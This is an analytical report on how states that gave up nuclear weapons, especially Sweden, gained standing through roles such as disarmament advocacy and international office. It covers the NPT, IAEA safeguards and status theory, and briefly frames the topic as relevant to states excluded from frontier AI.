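# Status substitutes for states that gave up nuclear weapons, and their relevance to states excluded from frontier AI

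## What the renouncing states gave up

Nuclear renunciation is a state's decision to end a nuclear weapons programme or give up weapons on its territory. Several states that renounced nuclear weapons also came to hold roles that other governments respected. Sweden became a leading advocate of disarmament, Switzerland hosted other countries' talks, Argentina exported research reactors, and South Africa helped broker the 1995 deal that made the main nuclear treaty permanent. Such a role can serve as a status substitute, giving a state standing it might otherwise have sought through the weapons. Whether these roles worked as substitutes, and whether anyone offered them for that purpose, also matters for AI, because an international agreement might one day ask most states to forgo frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time.

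Any answer has to start from what each state actually had to lose, which ranged from filing cabinets of calculations to finished bombs.

### One treaty, two classes of state

Nearly every government belongs to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

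The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in 1964 (US Department of Energy, 2021). Any other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons. South Africa had made six bombs and still joined on those terms. India first tested in 1974, too late to qualify, and has not joined.

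Moving the treaty's cutoff date would require an amendment approved by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors. In practice, no other state can become a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, whether through good behaviour or by building a bomb.

The bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states has three parts. In Article II, the non-nuclear states agree not to make nuclear weapons, receive them from anyone, or seek help in making them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls mainly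 on the five nuclear-weapon states.

Some of these promises are firmer than others. Inspectors check that states keep their promise not to acquire weapons, but nobody inspects progress towards disarmament. The nearest thing to a deadline in Article VI is the phrase "at an early date", which applies to ending the arms race. Governments have argued about this for decades. At their five-yearly review of the treaty in May 2026, they failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found divisions over all three parts of the bargain.

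Under the treaty, the non-nuclear states get technology and a promise of negotiation. None of its eleven articles offers a renouncing state an office, a seat or a title, so any honours these states enjoyed came from elsewhere.

### What the inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and verifies that it stays civil. This verification is called safeguards, and Article III of the NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material for peaceful use.

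Safeguards work rather like an audit. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors visit to compare what they find with the state's reports, and between visits they rely on cameras and tamper-proof seals to show whether anyone has moved anything. The work follows an annual cycle, which begins, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, with the agency gathering and reviewing all the relevant information it can get about the state.

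Inspectors cannot easily find undeclared nuclear material by checking a state's records. The IAEA therefore also offers the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those states. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. Verification also depends on states letting inspectors in. In June 2026, the agency's head told its board that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year (IAEA 2026, reproduced by Iran Watch).

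Safeguards also track nuclear material, so inspectors have very little to measure when a physicist works out the design of a hypothetical bomb. Some of the states below gave up a good deal of this kind of design work.

### How many states turned back

*Much Ado about Nothing* (Prosser, 2017) counts 31 states that have had nuclear ambitions since 1945 and lists 22 that reversed course, including Iran, which stopped in 1979 and started again in 1984. The remaining nine match the number of states that have nuclear weapons today. The article is mainly about Iran and argues that governments tend to drop nuclear ambitions when these endanger kinds of standing they value more.

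Turning back has been the usual outcome, but the count is broad. Prosser uses three levels of involvement, which are deliberation, pursuit and possession. Deliberation requires only that a government's leaders considered getting the weapons or authorised research with weapons applications for defence purposes. Norway, which stopped in 1950, therefore appears on the same list as South Africa, the only state listed that had possessed a bomb of its own. Canada, Egypt and Japan each reversed twice, because they reconsidered the question for a year or two after first turning back. The data end in 2007.

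Prosser's list omits Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up and gave them up in the 1990s. Prosser leaves them out because they did not have operational control of the weapons and had never decided to acquire them. That is sensible in a study of why governments abandon their own nuclear plans, but it would be a mistake in a study of what states received for giving weapons up, because Ukraine and Kazakhstan gave up more warheads than all the states on Prosser's list combined.

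### Eight states and what they had

A state can get the material for a bomb by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the readily fissile kind of uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it for weapons if run for longer. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel.

| State | What it gave up | How far it had got | End date |
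|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapons research and preparations | Design work and a plan for 100 tactical weapons; no reprocessing plant | 1968 or 1972 |
| Switzerland | Studies and plans | Cost estimates and a proposed arsenal; no production | 1969 or 1988 |
| Argentina | Enrichment outside safeguards, ambiguous military projects | Working enrichment technology; no weapon | 1990 |
| Brazil | Enrichment outside safeguards, secret military projects | Working enrichment technology; no weapon | 1990 |
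| South Africa | Its own arsenal | Six finished devices and part of a seventh | 1989 to 1991 |
| Kazakhstan | Soviet weapons on its soil | Complete warheads under Moscow's operational control | 1995 |
| Ukraine | Soviet weapons on its soil | Complete warheads under Moscow's operational control | 1996 |
| Libya | A clandestine, largely imported programme | Enrichment equipment and foreign designs; no weapon | 2003 |

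Sweden came closer to building a bomb than its later reputation might suggest. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a civilian nuclear programme planned so that it could also supply a military one. The state company AB Atomenergi would build reactors and produce plutonium, while the defence research agency (FOA) worked on the weapons. By 1955 FOA had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium. Parliament never voted to go ahead. In 1958 it instead paid for "protection research", which was officially the study of how to defend the country against nuclear attack. In practice, FOA used it as cover to continue studying weapons design and costs. When Sweden stopped, it still lacked a reprocessing plant and a supply of heavy water, which its chosen type of reactor needed, and it had not finished adapting an aircraft to carry the bomb.

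Switzerland gave up ambitious plans for a nuclear arsenal. The government bought about ten tonnes of uranium oxide in the 1950s, and in 1964 its military planners recommended about 100 bombs, 50 artillery shells and 100 rockets within fifteen years. There were also plans for seven underground tests in an uninhabited part of the country. But the defence budget ran into trouble in 1964, and production never began.

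What Argentina and Brazil gave up is harder to describe, because neither ever announced that it wanted a bomb. Both had long periods of military rule, learned to enrich uranium in plants closed to outside inspectors, and stayed outside the NPT until the 1990s. They gave up mostly secrecy and the freedom of action that came with it, but kept the enrichment technology.

South Africa unambiguously gave up nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, lists six air-deliverable "gun-type" weapons, a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Each held 50 to 60 kilograms of the uranium and had an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990 but did not tell parliament about the weapons until March 1993. IAEA inspectors confirmed the dismantlement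 that summer. South Africa still holds highly enriched uranium for civil use, under safeguards.

Ukraine and Kazakhstan each inherited more than a thousand strategic warheads, far more than Britain or France had. They physically held the weapons, but the means to fire them remained in Moscow. Libya, by contrast, had full control over its programme, but the programme could not yet produce anything. Libya had been a party to the NPT since 1975, but it secretly bought enrichment equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

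### Why the dates differ

Anyone who looks these programmes up will find authors giving different end dates. Mostly they disagree about what counts as an ending.

Jonter dates the formal end of the Swedish programme to 1968, when Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August. Prosser puts the reversal in 1972, probably because Prosser's definition of ambition counts authorised defence research with weapons applications as enough to keep a state on the list. The end of the programme is hard to date because Sweden had spent ten years doing its weapons research under another name, and signing the treaty did not necessarily stop that research. Sweden also never formally decided to build the bomb, so it had no such decision to reverse.

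Switzerland's renunciation took even longer to complete. Prosser dates it to 1969, when the country signed the NPT, but Switzerland did not ratify the treaty until 1977, and a government committee kept studying the nuclear option in case the treaty collapsed. The committee met 27 times before the authorities dissolved it at the end of 1988. South Africa's renunciation could reasonably be dated to 1989, when the government halted the programme, to 1990, when de Klerk ordered the weapons destroyed, or to 1991, when the country joined the NPT. Prosser uses 1991.

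A difference of a few years matters because the order of events determines whether an honour could have been a reward for renunciation. Sweden took its seat on the UN-backed disarmament committee in Geneva in 1962, before its programme ended by anyone's dating, so the seat can't have been a reward for ending it. The Swiss case is less clear, because anything Switzerland received in the 1970s came after its renunciation by one date and before it by the other.

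### Unequal losses

The eight states gave up such different things that no single honour could have compensated them all equally.

Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, which most Swedes had come to oppose. In polls that Jonter cites, supporters of a Swedish bomb narrowly outnumbered opponents in 1957, by 40 per cent to 36, but by 1965 only 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent against. Sweden therefore had little to be compensated for, and a respected role in disarmament talks could plausibly have been enough. Argentina and Brazil kept their technology, so a role in the nuclear world would have been an addition to it. South Africa destroyed actual weapons, but according to NTI its government had by then decided that the country would gain more by giving them up than by keeping them. Libya gave up equipment that by 2003 may have been valuable mainly for what other governments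 would offer in exchange for its removal.

Ukraine is the hardest to classify. It gave up more warheads than any of the others, but perhaps very little usable military power, since it couldn't fire them. Its government still had a large, nuclear-armed neighbour to worry about, which is a concern about security more than status. A seat on the IAEA's board, which might have meant a good deal to a country like Sweden, would have done nothing to protect Ukraine's border.

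## What a status substitute is and how to recognise one

Governments usually want both status and security, and they often talk about one when they mean the other.

Status is a state's rank, or its membership in a valued group, as other states recognise it. *Status in World Politics*, by Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, defines it as collective beliefs about where a state ranks on things that people value, such as wealth, military strength, culture and diplomatic weight. A government therefore can't award itself status, and its resources alone don't determine it. After the Second World War, France lacked the material strength to earn a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council, but it got them because the existing great powers treated it as one of them.

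A status substitute is a role, office, seat or form of recognition that gives a state standing it might otherwise have sought through a capability it forgoes. The idea only makes sense if some governments want nuclear weapons partly for status. Sagan (1996) argued in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* that some do, and that the weapons can be symbols of modernity and identity as well as means of defence.

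### Security, wealth, influence and self-respect

Security is safety from attack. A respected state can still suffer an invasion, and a state can be perfectly safe without anyone admiring it.

Wealth is closer to status, since rich states tend to rank high, but the two often don't match. The political scientist Marina Duque measures status by the network of embassies that states open in each other's capitals. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes in its account of Duque's book that it is easy to find mismatches between what states have and how others regard them.

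Influence is the ability to change what other governments do. Status may help a state gain influence but does not guarantee it. Presiding over the 2026 NPT review conference gave Viet Nam a visible and respected position but not the power to make other governments agree. Paul and colleagues also insist that other states defer to a high-status state voluntarily, so a state that others obey out of fear has power over them rather than status. A nuclear weapon might bring its owner some of each.

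Self-respect is the hardest to separate from status. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed psychological research on individuals and found that people's self-esteem appears to depend on the respect they get from others. Something similar may happen to nations. When Brazil won the right to host the 2016 Olympics, President Lula wept and declared that the country had moved from second class to first, which Prosser uses to show how openly some leaders care about rank. But a country can also gain self-respect without gaining status, for example if its government persuades voters that giving up the bomb was noble but other governments don't notice.

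### Rank and membership

A positional good is worth less to its holder as more others have it. Rank is the clearest case, because only one state can be first, and not every state can have high status, since that means ranking above others.

Membership works differently, because a club can admit newcomers without demoting anyone. When a colony becomes a sovereign state, for example, existing states are no less sovereign than before. But if a club admits too many members, belonging no longer means much, which is why elite groups restrict entry. Clubs can also be informal. Roren counts categories such as the Nordic states or the middle powers alongside organisations such as NATO and the European Union.

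States keep competing for status after they join a club. Before 1871, Prussia counted as a great power, but a lesser one. After unification, Germany's leaders wanted it to be at least Britain's equal, and this ambition led to a naval race and a search for colonies. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, describes competition to enter a club and then among its members. Canada and Italy both belong to the G7 and NATO, and Freedman suggests that each cares far more about how it compares with the other than with Belarus or the United States.

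Scholars' definitions of status often combine rank and membership, as this one does. MacDonald and Parent complain in *The Status of Status in World Politics* that this conceals contradictions between the two. Their complaint is fair, and the difference matters in practice for renouncing states. An office that one state holds at a time can set that state apart, but thirty governments can't hold it at once. All thirty can be given membership, though it distinguishes them only from states that remain outside.

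The NPT is an extreme example. Almost every state has joined it, so staying out is conspicuous. According to Sagan, quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus, the treaty changed which club was worth joining. Before it existed, a Ukraine that kept nuclear weapons would have been in the company of France and China. By the 1990s it would have joined India, Pakistan, Iraq and North Korea. Membership of the treaty could spare a state that embarrassment, but could do little to raise its status.

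### Three ways to move up

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko 2010) explains the behaviour of dissatisfied states with social identity theory, from social psychology. According to the theory, people want their groups to have a distinctive and positive identity, and if their group ranks low, they look for a way to improve its position.

Larson and Shevchenko's *Quest for Status* sorts the ways that states seek status into emulation, competition and creativity. A state that emulates adopts the practices of the higher group and hopes to be admitted. A state that competes tries to beat the higher group at whatever already earns that group respect, and a creative state tries to excel at something else. *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003) describes two forms of creativity: finding a new field in which to be compared, and presenting as good a trait that others look down on. Its example is Mikhail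 Gorbachev, who promoted principles for a new world order in the late 1980s. This offered the Soviet Union a way to be great without the old military commitments he was retreating from.

Status substitutes belong mostly with creativity, because building the bomb is competition, and emulation can't get a state into the group of recognised nuclear powers, which the NPT limits to states that tested a weapon before 1967. A state without nuclear weapons can become known as a mediator, which is a new field of comparison, or it can present its lack of a bomb as proof of good character, which turns a weakness into a merit. Some substitutes fit better under emulation. For example, a government that other states have shunned may adopt their rules to regain its place among ordinary states.

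*Prestige Matters*, a 2010 policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko, describes China and Russia using all three strategies. In the 1990s the United States made entry to bodies such as the G7 and the World Trade Organization conditional on progress towards democracy and free markets. Both countries reformed to some extent but were still left out. They then competed. China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait, which frightened its neighbours, and Russia looked for partners against the United States but found none. After that, both tried something new. China sponsored six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and after September 2001 Russia presented itself as America's equal partner against terrorism.

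Russia shared intelligence, accepted American bases in Central Asia and gave up its bases in Cuba and Vietnam. But the Bush administration was unwilling to treat it as an equal, and by August 2008 Russian troops were in Georgia. Larson and Shevchenko are writing about great powers, so the case doesn't apply directly to Sweden or Argentina, but it suggests that even an inventive role depends on whether other governments choose to acknowledge it.

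Some new roles probably win recognition more easily than others. Freedman argues that states accept a new status symbol most easily when its promoters can link it to something states already admire, which among the great powers is mostly visible material and technical strength. Freedman's subject is green energy, which is expensive and technically demanding and so might appeal to governments that once competed over battleships. If the same holds for smaller states, exporting reactors should earn recognition more readily than making speeches about restraint. This is an extrapolation, because Freedman deliberately leaves smaller states aside and thinks that different groups of states follow different rules.

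Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, objects that theories of this kind apply findings about individuals to states, treating a country as one person. Ward starts instead from the people inside it, who have different interests and react differently to worries about the nation's standing. Some identify less with the nation, and others want to emulate the leading states, transform the order or reject it. Chairing a committee in Geneva might matter to a diplomat but not to a general who loses a weapons budget, so it is a poor substitute if the general can block the decision.

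### Prosser's account of why states turn back

Prosser has the fullest theory connecting status with giving up nuclear weapons. It starts from the sociologist Johan Galtung's work in the 1960s on what he called status disequilibrium.

People rank on several scales at once, including income, education and occupation. Those who rank low on all of them tend not to feel entitled to more, but those who rank high on one and low on another are respected in some settings and snubbed in others, which frustrates them. Prosser cites a study by the sociologist Gary Rush, who found that people with mismatched ranks were more prone to right-wing extremism. Galtung applied the idea to states, arguing that a state with mismatched ranks has both the resources and the sense of grievance to turn aggressive, unless it has some less provocative way to rise, which is what a status substitute is meant to provide.

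Prosser's own addition is that the bomb can look like a quick cure for the mismatch. Three kinds of state should feel the pull most:

- major powers without nuclear weapons, as France once was
- large states just below that level which have no permanent Security Council seat, such as India
- diplomatically isolated states, such as North Korea

Prosser's table of status dimensions has ten scales. Five are autonomy, total GDP, GDP per person, population and territory. The other five matter more here, because an honour cannot, for example, enlarge a country's territory. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from Prosser.

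| Dimension | Prosser's main indicators | A role that might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic-political | Recognition by other states, mediation, part in international organisations | Host of negotiations |
| Rule defender | Compliance with international law, protecting a rule-based system | Inspector |
| Progressive reformer | Foreign aid, promotion of causes such as human rights | Disarmament advocate |
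| Technical-scientific | Scientists and engineers, high-technology companies, Nobel prizes | Reactor exporter |
| Power | Permanent Security Council seat, conventional forces, nuclear weapons | A permanent seat, if anyone offered one |

Nuclear weapons add directly to a state's power, but their effect on the other dimensions of status has changed over time. In the 1940s and 1950s, governments associated them with scientific and economic progress, so building them could raise a state's standing more generally. From the 1960s, a norm against their spread took hold, and a state that pursued them began to look like a rule-breaker. Governments that cared about their reputation for obeying the law or doing good now risked damaging it by seeking the bomb.

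Prosser derives three pathways to reversal from this. In the first, diplomatic integration, an isolated state starts to rejoin international life. Its old grievance fades, and it gains new standing that a weapons programme could wreck. Prosser places South Africa, Libya and South Korea in this category. President de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in June 1990 that the country must secure "its rightful place in the community of nations".

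Middle states take the second pathway. They are not major powers, and they seek standing through mediation, peacekeeping and support for international rules. Prosser's examples are Sweden and Switzerland. This pathway was common in the 1960s and 1970s, when the norm was new, and has been less common since.

The third is military delegitimisation, in which the armed forces lose their influence over what a country regards as greatness. Prosser's indicator is a substantial fall in military spending as a share of GDP. Brazil's generals had treated the bomb largely as a symbol of world-power status, but their idea of status stopped guiding policy after their regime ended in the 1980s. Argentina appears to fit as well, and perhaps Germany and Japan.

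As a second condition, each pathway requires the threat from outside to be falling. Prosser measures this by the number of disputes a state has with other states. Sweden's fear of a war with the Soviet Union eased as the superpowers' relations improved, and Brazil had settled its quarrel with Argentina over the River Plate area in 1979. It is hard to say whether status made a difference of its own in such cases, because both conditions arrived together.

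None of the three pathways requires anyone to offer the renouncing state a role. Prosser mostly describes governments that already want a certain kind of standing, which the bomb would damage. With a status substitute, a government gets from a role some of the standing it would have sought from the bomb. The two can look the same from outside. If most reversals happen because the bomb would damage the standing a government already wants, diplomats would do better to make the weapon disreputable than to offer roles.

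Prosser does not apply the pathways to major powers, or to nuclear-armed states just below that rank. These governments are used to being at the top and would see disarmament as a demotion. Persuading them to disarm would probably require the strongest states to change their idea of what makes a leading power, and Prosser suggests that giving nuclear arsenals a smaller part in their military doctrines might be a start. Brazil, Germany and Japan show that large states can turn back if they haven't yet acquired the weapons.

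### Promised, given or built

A real status substitute may never have been part of a bargain, whereas an inducement is a benefit promised before a state decides, in order to change the decision. Sagan once proposed an inducement that would have given Japan, Germany and India permanent seats on the Security Council on condition that they stayed non-nuclear. Nobody adopted the proposal, and India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

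A reward is a benefit given after the decision, whether or not anyone had promised it. A promised benefit that the other side delivers is therefore both an inducement and a reward. A benefit that nobody had mentioned beforehand is only a reward, and it can't have influenced the decision unless the government expected it anyway. Such expectations are hard for historians to trace, because a government can reasonably guess that good behaviour will be rewarded without a written offer.

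A self-made role is a position that a state builds through its own diplomacy, without being offered it. The role brings status only once other states accept it. This kind of role is the least convenient for anyone designing a future agreement, because a negotiator can copy an inducement that worked but can't easily promise another country the kind of reputation that Sweden took years to build.

### Five questions for every case

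The same five questions will help to sort the cases that follow.

1. When was the role available, relative to the decision to renounce?
2. Who could confer it, and who could take it away?
3. Did the people who made the decision say they valued it?
4. What material benefit came with it?
5. How long did it last?

Timing can rule out an explanation, as it did for the idea that Sweden's seat in Geneva was a reward, but it can't show that an explanation is correct. Even if a state gained a role before it decided to give up nuclear weapons, the role may not have influenced the decision.

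It matters who can grant or withdraw a role, because a rival government that controls it can use it to apply pressure. Prosser remarks that diplomatic shortfalls are especially vexing because fixing them often depends on other states. A reputation among many foreign ministries takes longer to build, but no single government can take it away.

Decision-makers' statements are the most direct evidence of motive and also the easiest to misread. De Klerk's words to parliament show what he was willing to say in public, to an audience that did not yet know about the bombs. Prosser thinks it plausible that governments often conceal status motives, above all on matters of security, so a government's silence about status is weak evidence that it had no such motive. Private papers from before the decision would be better evidence than a memoir written long after it. Ward's objection applies here too,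 because it matters which officials valued the role and whether they had a say in the decision.

Material benefits can produce an effect that a historian attributes to honour. Duration distinguishes standing from brief acclaim. Russia's partnership with the United States, for example, began in 2001 and had soured well before the end of the decade.

### A reactor deal as a test

Suppose a state gives up a weapons programme, and a nuclear power then agrees to build it a civil reactor. The state gets electricity, which is a material benefit, and perhaps a reputation as a country that others trust with advanced technology. It isn't obvious whether the deal is a status substitute.

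Two thought experiments help to separate the reactor deal's practical value from the status it brings. If both governments could keep the deal secret, the reactor would still supply electricity but would bring no status, because nobody else would know about it. If every neighbouring country got an identical reactor, the electricity would be worth as much as before, but the deal would bring less distinction. A government that would happily accept either arrangement wants the electricity, while one that insists on a signing ceremony and objects when its rival gets the same terms wants status as well.

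The 2005 nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and India gave India considerable standing, but it was not a status substitute because India kept its nuclear weapons. Paul and colleagues treat the agreement as a case of status accommodation, in which higher-ranking states acknowledge another state's enhanced rights or responsibilities. To make the agreement, the United States had to abandon its strict non-proliferation policy and recognise India as a state with nuclear weapons, a status India can't obtain under the NPT.

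For a state that has given up nuclear weapons, whether a deal is a status substitute depends largely on whether its terms are special. An ordinary reactor contract is a material benefit, because it mostly delivers cooperation already promised under Article IV of the NPT. But if the supplier waives a restriction that still binds comparable states, the waiver is a form of recognition and counts as a status substitute, even if the government cared more about the electricity.

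## Sweden and moral leadership in disarmament

Sweden is a less clear case of a status substitute than it first appears. It gave up its plans for a bomb and became one of the world's best-known advocates of disarmament, but the advocacy began more than ten years before it signed the NPT, and for much of that time its defence scientists were still studying weapons design.

A state has moral leadership when other governments accept that its own conduct entitles it to tell them how to behave. This is a form of what Larson and Shevchenko call creativity. It probably works best for a country that could have built the weapon, since a state gets little credit for declining a weapon it could not have built.

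### Campaigning with the option still open

Sweden joined the UN Security Council in January 1957 and proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests that same month. Prime Minister Tage Erlander had initially favoured a Swedish bomb and was only then beginning to have doubts.

The foreign minister, Östen Undén, had opposed the bomb since the early 1950s. In 1961 he asked Alva Myrdal, a sociologist who had just been ambassador to India, to work out a disarmament policy. The result was the Undén plan, under which countries without nuclear weapons would form a voluntary club. Members would promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and not to allow anyone else's on their territory, as the historian Aryo Makko describes in *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*, a collection edited by Jonter and Rosengren.

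The United States and many of its NATO allies opposed the plan, while Denmark, Norway, Canada and Finland gave it considerable support, according to *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025). In December 1961 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution based on the plan, which asked the Secretary-General to find out under what conditions states would forgo nuclear weapons. The Swedish resolution did not pass by consensus, unlike an Irish resolution at the same session that called for a non-proliferation treaty. The club was never formed. Annika Norlin, who wrote a study of the plan, thought it important but little more than a survey of UN members.

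Sweden gained a more lasting platform in March 1962, when it joined the new Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva as one of eight countries outside the two blocs. Myrdal ran Sweden's disarmament policy for the next eleven years. The Swedish delegation worked mainly on a ban on nuclear tests, including the technical problem of verifying compliance. Brodén and colleagues credit these efforts with leading to the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Their assessment is generous, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the treaty among themselves.

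Underground tests were harder to ban because a distant explosion can look like a small earthquake. Swedish seismologists became prominent in telling the two apart. FOA, the agency that had studied bomb design, ran a seismic observatory at Hagfors. In 1976 Sweden proposed the expert group in Geneva that later designed a worldwide monitoring network, and Swedish scientists chaired the group. The network became part of the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996. Norway, a NATO member, also contributed a great deal to the network and hosts its largest station, so a country could earn this kind of respect without being neutral.

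In 1966 Sweden also founded the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which became a leading centre for research on armaments and disarmament. By then Sweden also had a seat at the Geneva disarmament talks and a disarmament minister, Myrdal, but it had not ruled out building nuclear weapons. Jonter and Rosengren call this a double-track policy. Sweden wanted to be able to build the weapons if treaty negotiations failed.

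### Myrdal's quarrel with the treaty

As Sweden's chief negotiator, Myrdal objected to the draft NPT because it required sacrifices from only one side. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* quotes her 1966 statement imagining an eleventh commandment against carrying nuclear weapons, in which she asked, "why should it only be valid for some?" In a paper she presented in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb the following year, she argued that the treaty would strengthen the nuclear club's position in the world.

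Myrdal instead proposed combining the non-proliferation treaty with a ban on all nuclear tests and a ban on producing more uranium and plutonium for weapons. She reasoned that the two bans would stop newcomers from building weapons as effectively as a pledge would, and would also bind the states that already had arsenals. She also thought the nuclear powers owed something in return if countries like Sweden were to renounce nuclear weapons permanently.

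That argument depended on Sweden not yet having renounced nuclear weapons. A state that had already done so could complain that the treaty was unfair, but it could no longer set conditions for giving up the bomb. Sweden's moral authority in the 1960s therefore came partly from keeping a weapons option open, which is hard to reconcile with the view that this authority was a reward for giving the option up.

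Sweden got only part of what it wanted. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty included the duty to negotiate that Sweden and other non-aligned states had pressed for, but the test ban took almost thirty more years, and governments have still not agreed on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Sweden also acted in its own interest during the negotiations. According to Bergenäs's history of Swedish policy for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it joined West Germany and Italy in insisting on a right to leave the treaty at three months' notice.

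### An admiring audience, and some critics

Other non-nuclear states seem to have listened to Sweden more readily than the nuclear powers did. Sweden had supporters among the non-aligned and other Nordic countries, but the superpowers moved much of their arms control into talks between themselves. Sweden gained considerable status but more modest influence, as this report distinguished the two earlier.

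During the 1990s critics attacked Sweden's image of itself as a "moral superpower", and the British writer Maurice Keens-Soper complained of the Swedes' "glutinous smugness". They could point to inconsistencies. Makko shows that at the European security conference of the 1970s Sweden concentrated on disarmament and stability and left human rights largely to others. Sweden was also heavily armed, with military spending per head among the highest in Europe. This would have made it easier for a Swedish government to recommend restraint without seeming reckless to its own voters.

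Bergenäs calls Sweden, Australia, Canada and Japan "White Knight" states because of their long records of promoting disarmament and non-proliferation. The last three are American allies, so the reputation must have rested on more than neutrality. Much of the work behind it was unglamorous. In the 1970s, for example, Sweden helped draw up the list of nuclear equipment and materials that suppliers agreed to export only under safeguards.

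### What the honours were for

In 1982 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded its peace prize jointly to Myrdal and the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles for their work on disarmament. This was the clearest recognition Sweden's disarmament diplomacy ever received, although it honored Myrdal's two decades of negotiating and writing rather than her government's 1968 decision. Myrdal was Sweden's leading moral voice on disarmament, but she defended abstention partly on security grounds. In her Nobel lecture, which Uppsala University's *Alva Myrdal* quotes, she argued that a country without nuclear arms runs less risk of being drawn into the great powers' orbit.

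Swedes also held a remarkable number of international offices for a country of about eight million people.

| Swede | Office | Years | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folke Bernadotte | UN mediator in Palestine | 1948 | Red Cross |
| Dag Hammarskjöld | UN Secretary-General | 1953–1961 | Economist and civil servant |
| Sigvard Eklund | Director General of the IAEA | 1961–1981 | Reactor physicist |
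| Hans Blix | Director General of the IAEA | 1981–1997 | Lawyer and former foreign minister |
| Rolf Ekéus | Head of the first UN inspection commission for Iraq | 1991–1997 | Diplomat |
| Hans Blix | Head of its successor | 2000–2003 | As above |

Bernadotte, Hammarskjöld and Eklund all took office before Sweden renounced nuclear weapons. Eklund came to the IAEA from AB Atomenergi, the state company that was to supply the plutonium for any Swedish bomb. The agency evidently didn't require its head to come from a country that had renounced nuclear weapons, and its first Director General, Sterling Cole, was an American.

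Sweden's neutrality explains the pattern better. During the Cold War both blocs had to work with whoever held these posts, and a Swede was easier for them to accept than a citizen of a NATO or Warsaw Pact country. Eklund also had the technical knowledge. Blix and Ekéus were not scientists, and were probably appointed more for their diplomatic experience and Sweden's reputation, which by then included nuclear restraint. If Sweden had been building a bomb, Iraq could easily have accused a Swedish inspector of hypocrisy. Restraint may have helped these two get their jobs, but there is no sign that anyone promised Sweden such posts for giving up its programme.

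### Whether the role caused the renunciation

Jonter, who reconstructed the Swedish decision from the archives, gives several causes, and a wish for standing abroad is not among them.

The first was domestic opposition. The governing Social Democrats were so divided that Inga Thorsson and Ulla Lindström left a party board meeting in protest in February 1956. Thorsson led the party's women's federation, which became the strongest opponent of the bomb. Erlander avoided a split by postponing the decision. Newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959, and public opinion turned against the weapons during the delay.

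The cost of nuclear weapons divided the Swedish armed forces. The army and navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear funding, and the air force worried that paying for a bomb would leave it without a new fighter aircraft. By 1965 the commander-in-chief was calling the question a political matter.

Sweden's civil nuclear aims also drew it away from a bomb, with encouragement from Washington. The Swedish programme relied on heavy-water reactors, which can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium suited to weapons. The United States cut the price of enriched uranium for light-water reactors, whose spent fuel is a poorer source of weapons material, and required buyers not to use the uranium for weapons. Sweden decided that its own type of reactor was too expensive. It had also come to depend on American missile technology, which gave the United States further leverage. By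 1960 Washington firmly opposed a Swedish bomb.

Lastly, the Swedish military came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden. An American policy document of 1960 said that the United States should be prepared to help, as part of a NATO or UN response, if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Bergenäs mentions analysts who suspect that the two countries had a deal. But Jonter found no evidence that the Americans told the Swedish government of their intention, so the Swedes may have largely inferred the protection that made the bomb seem unnecessary.

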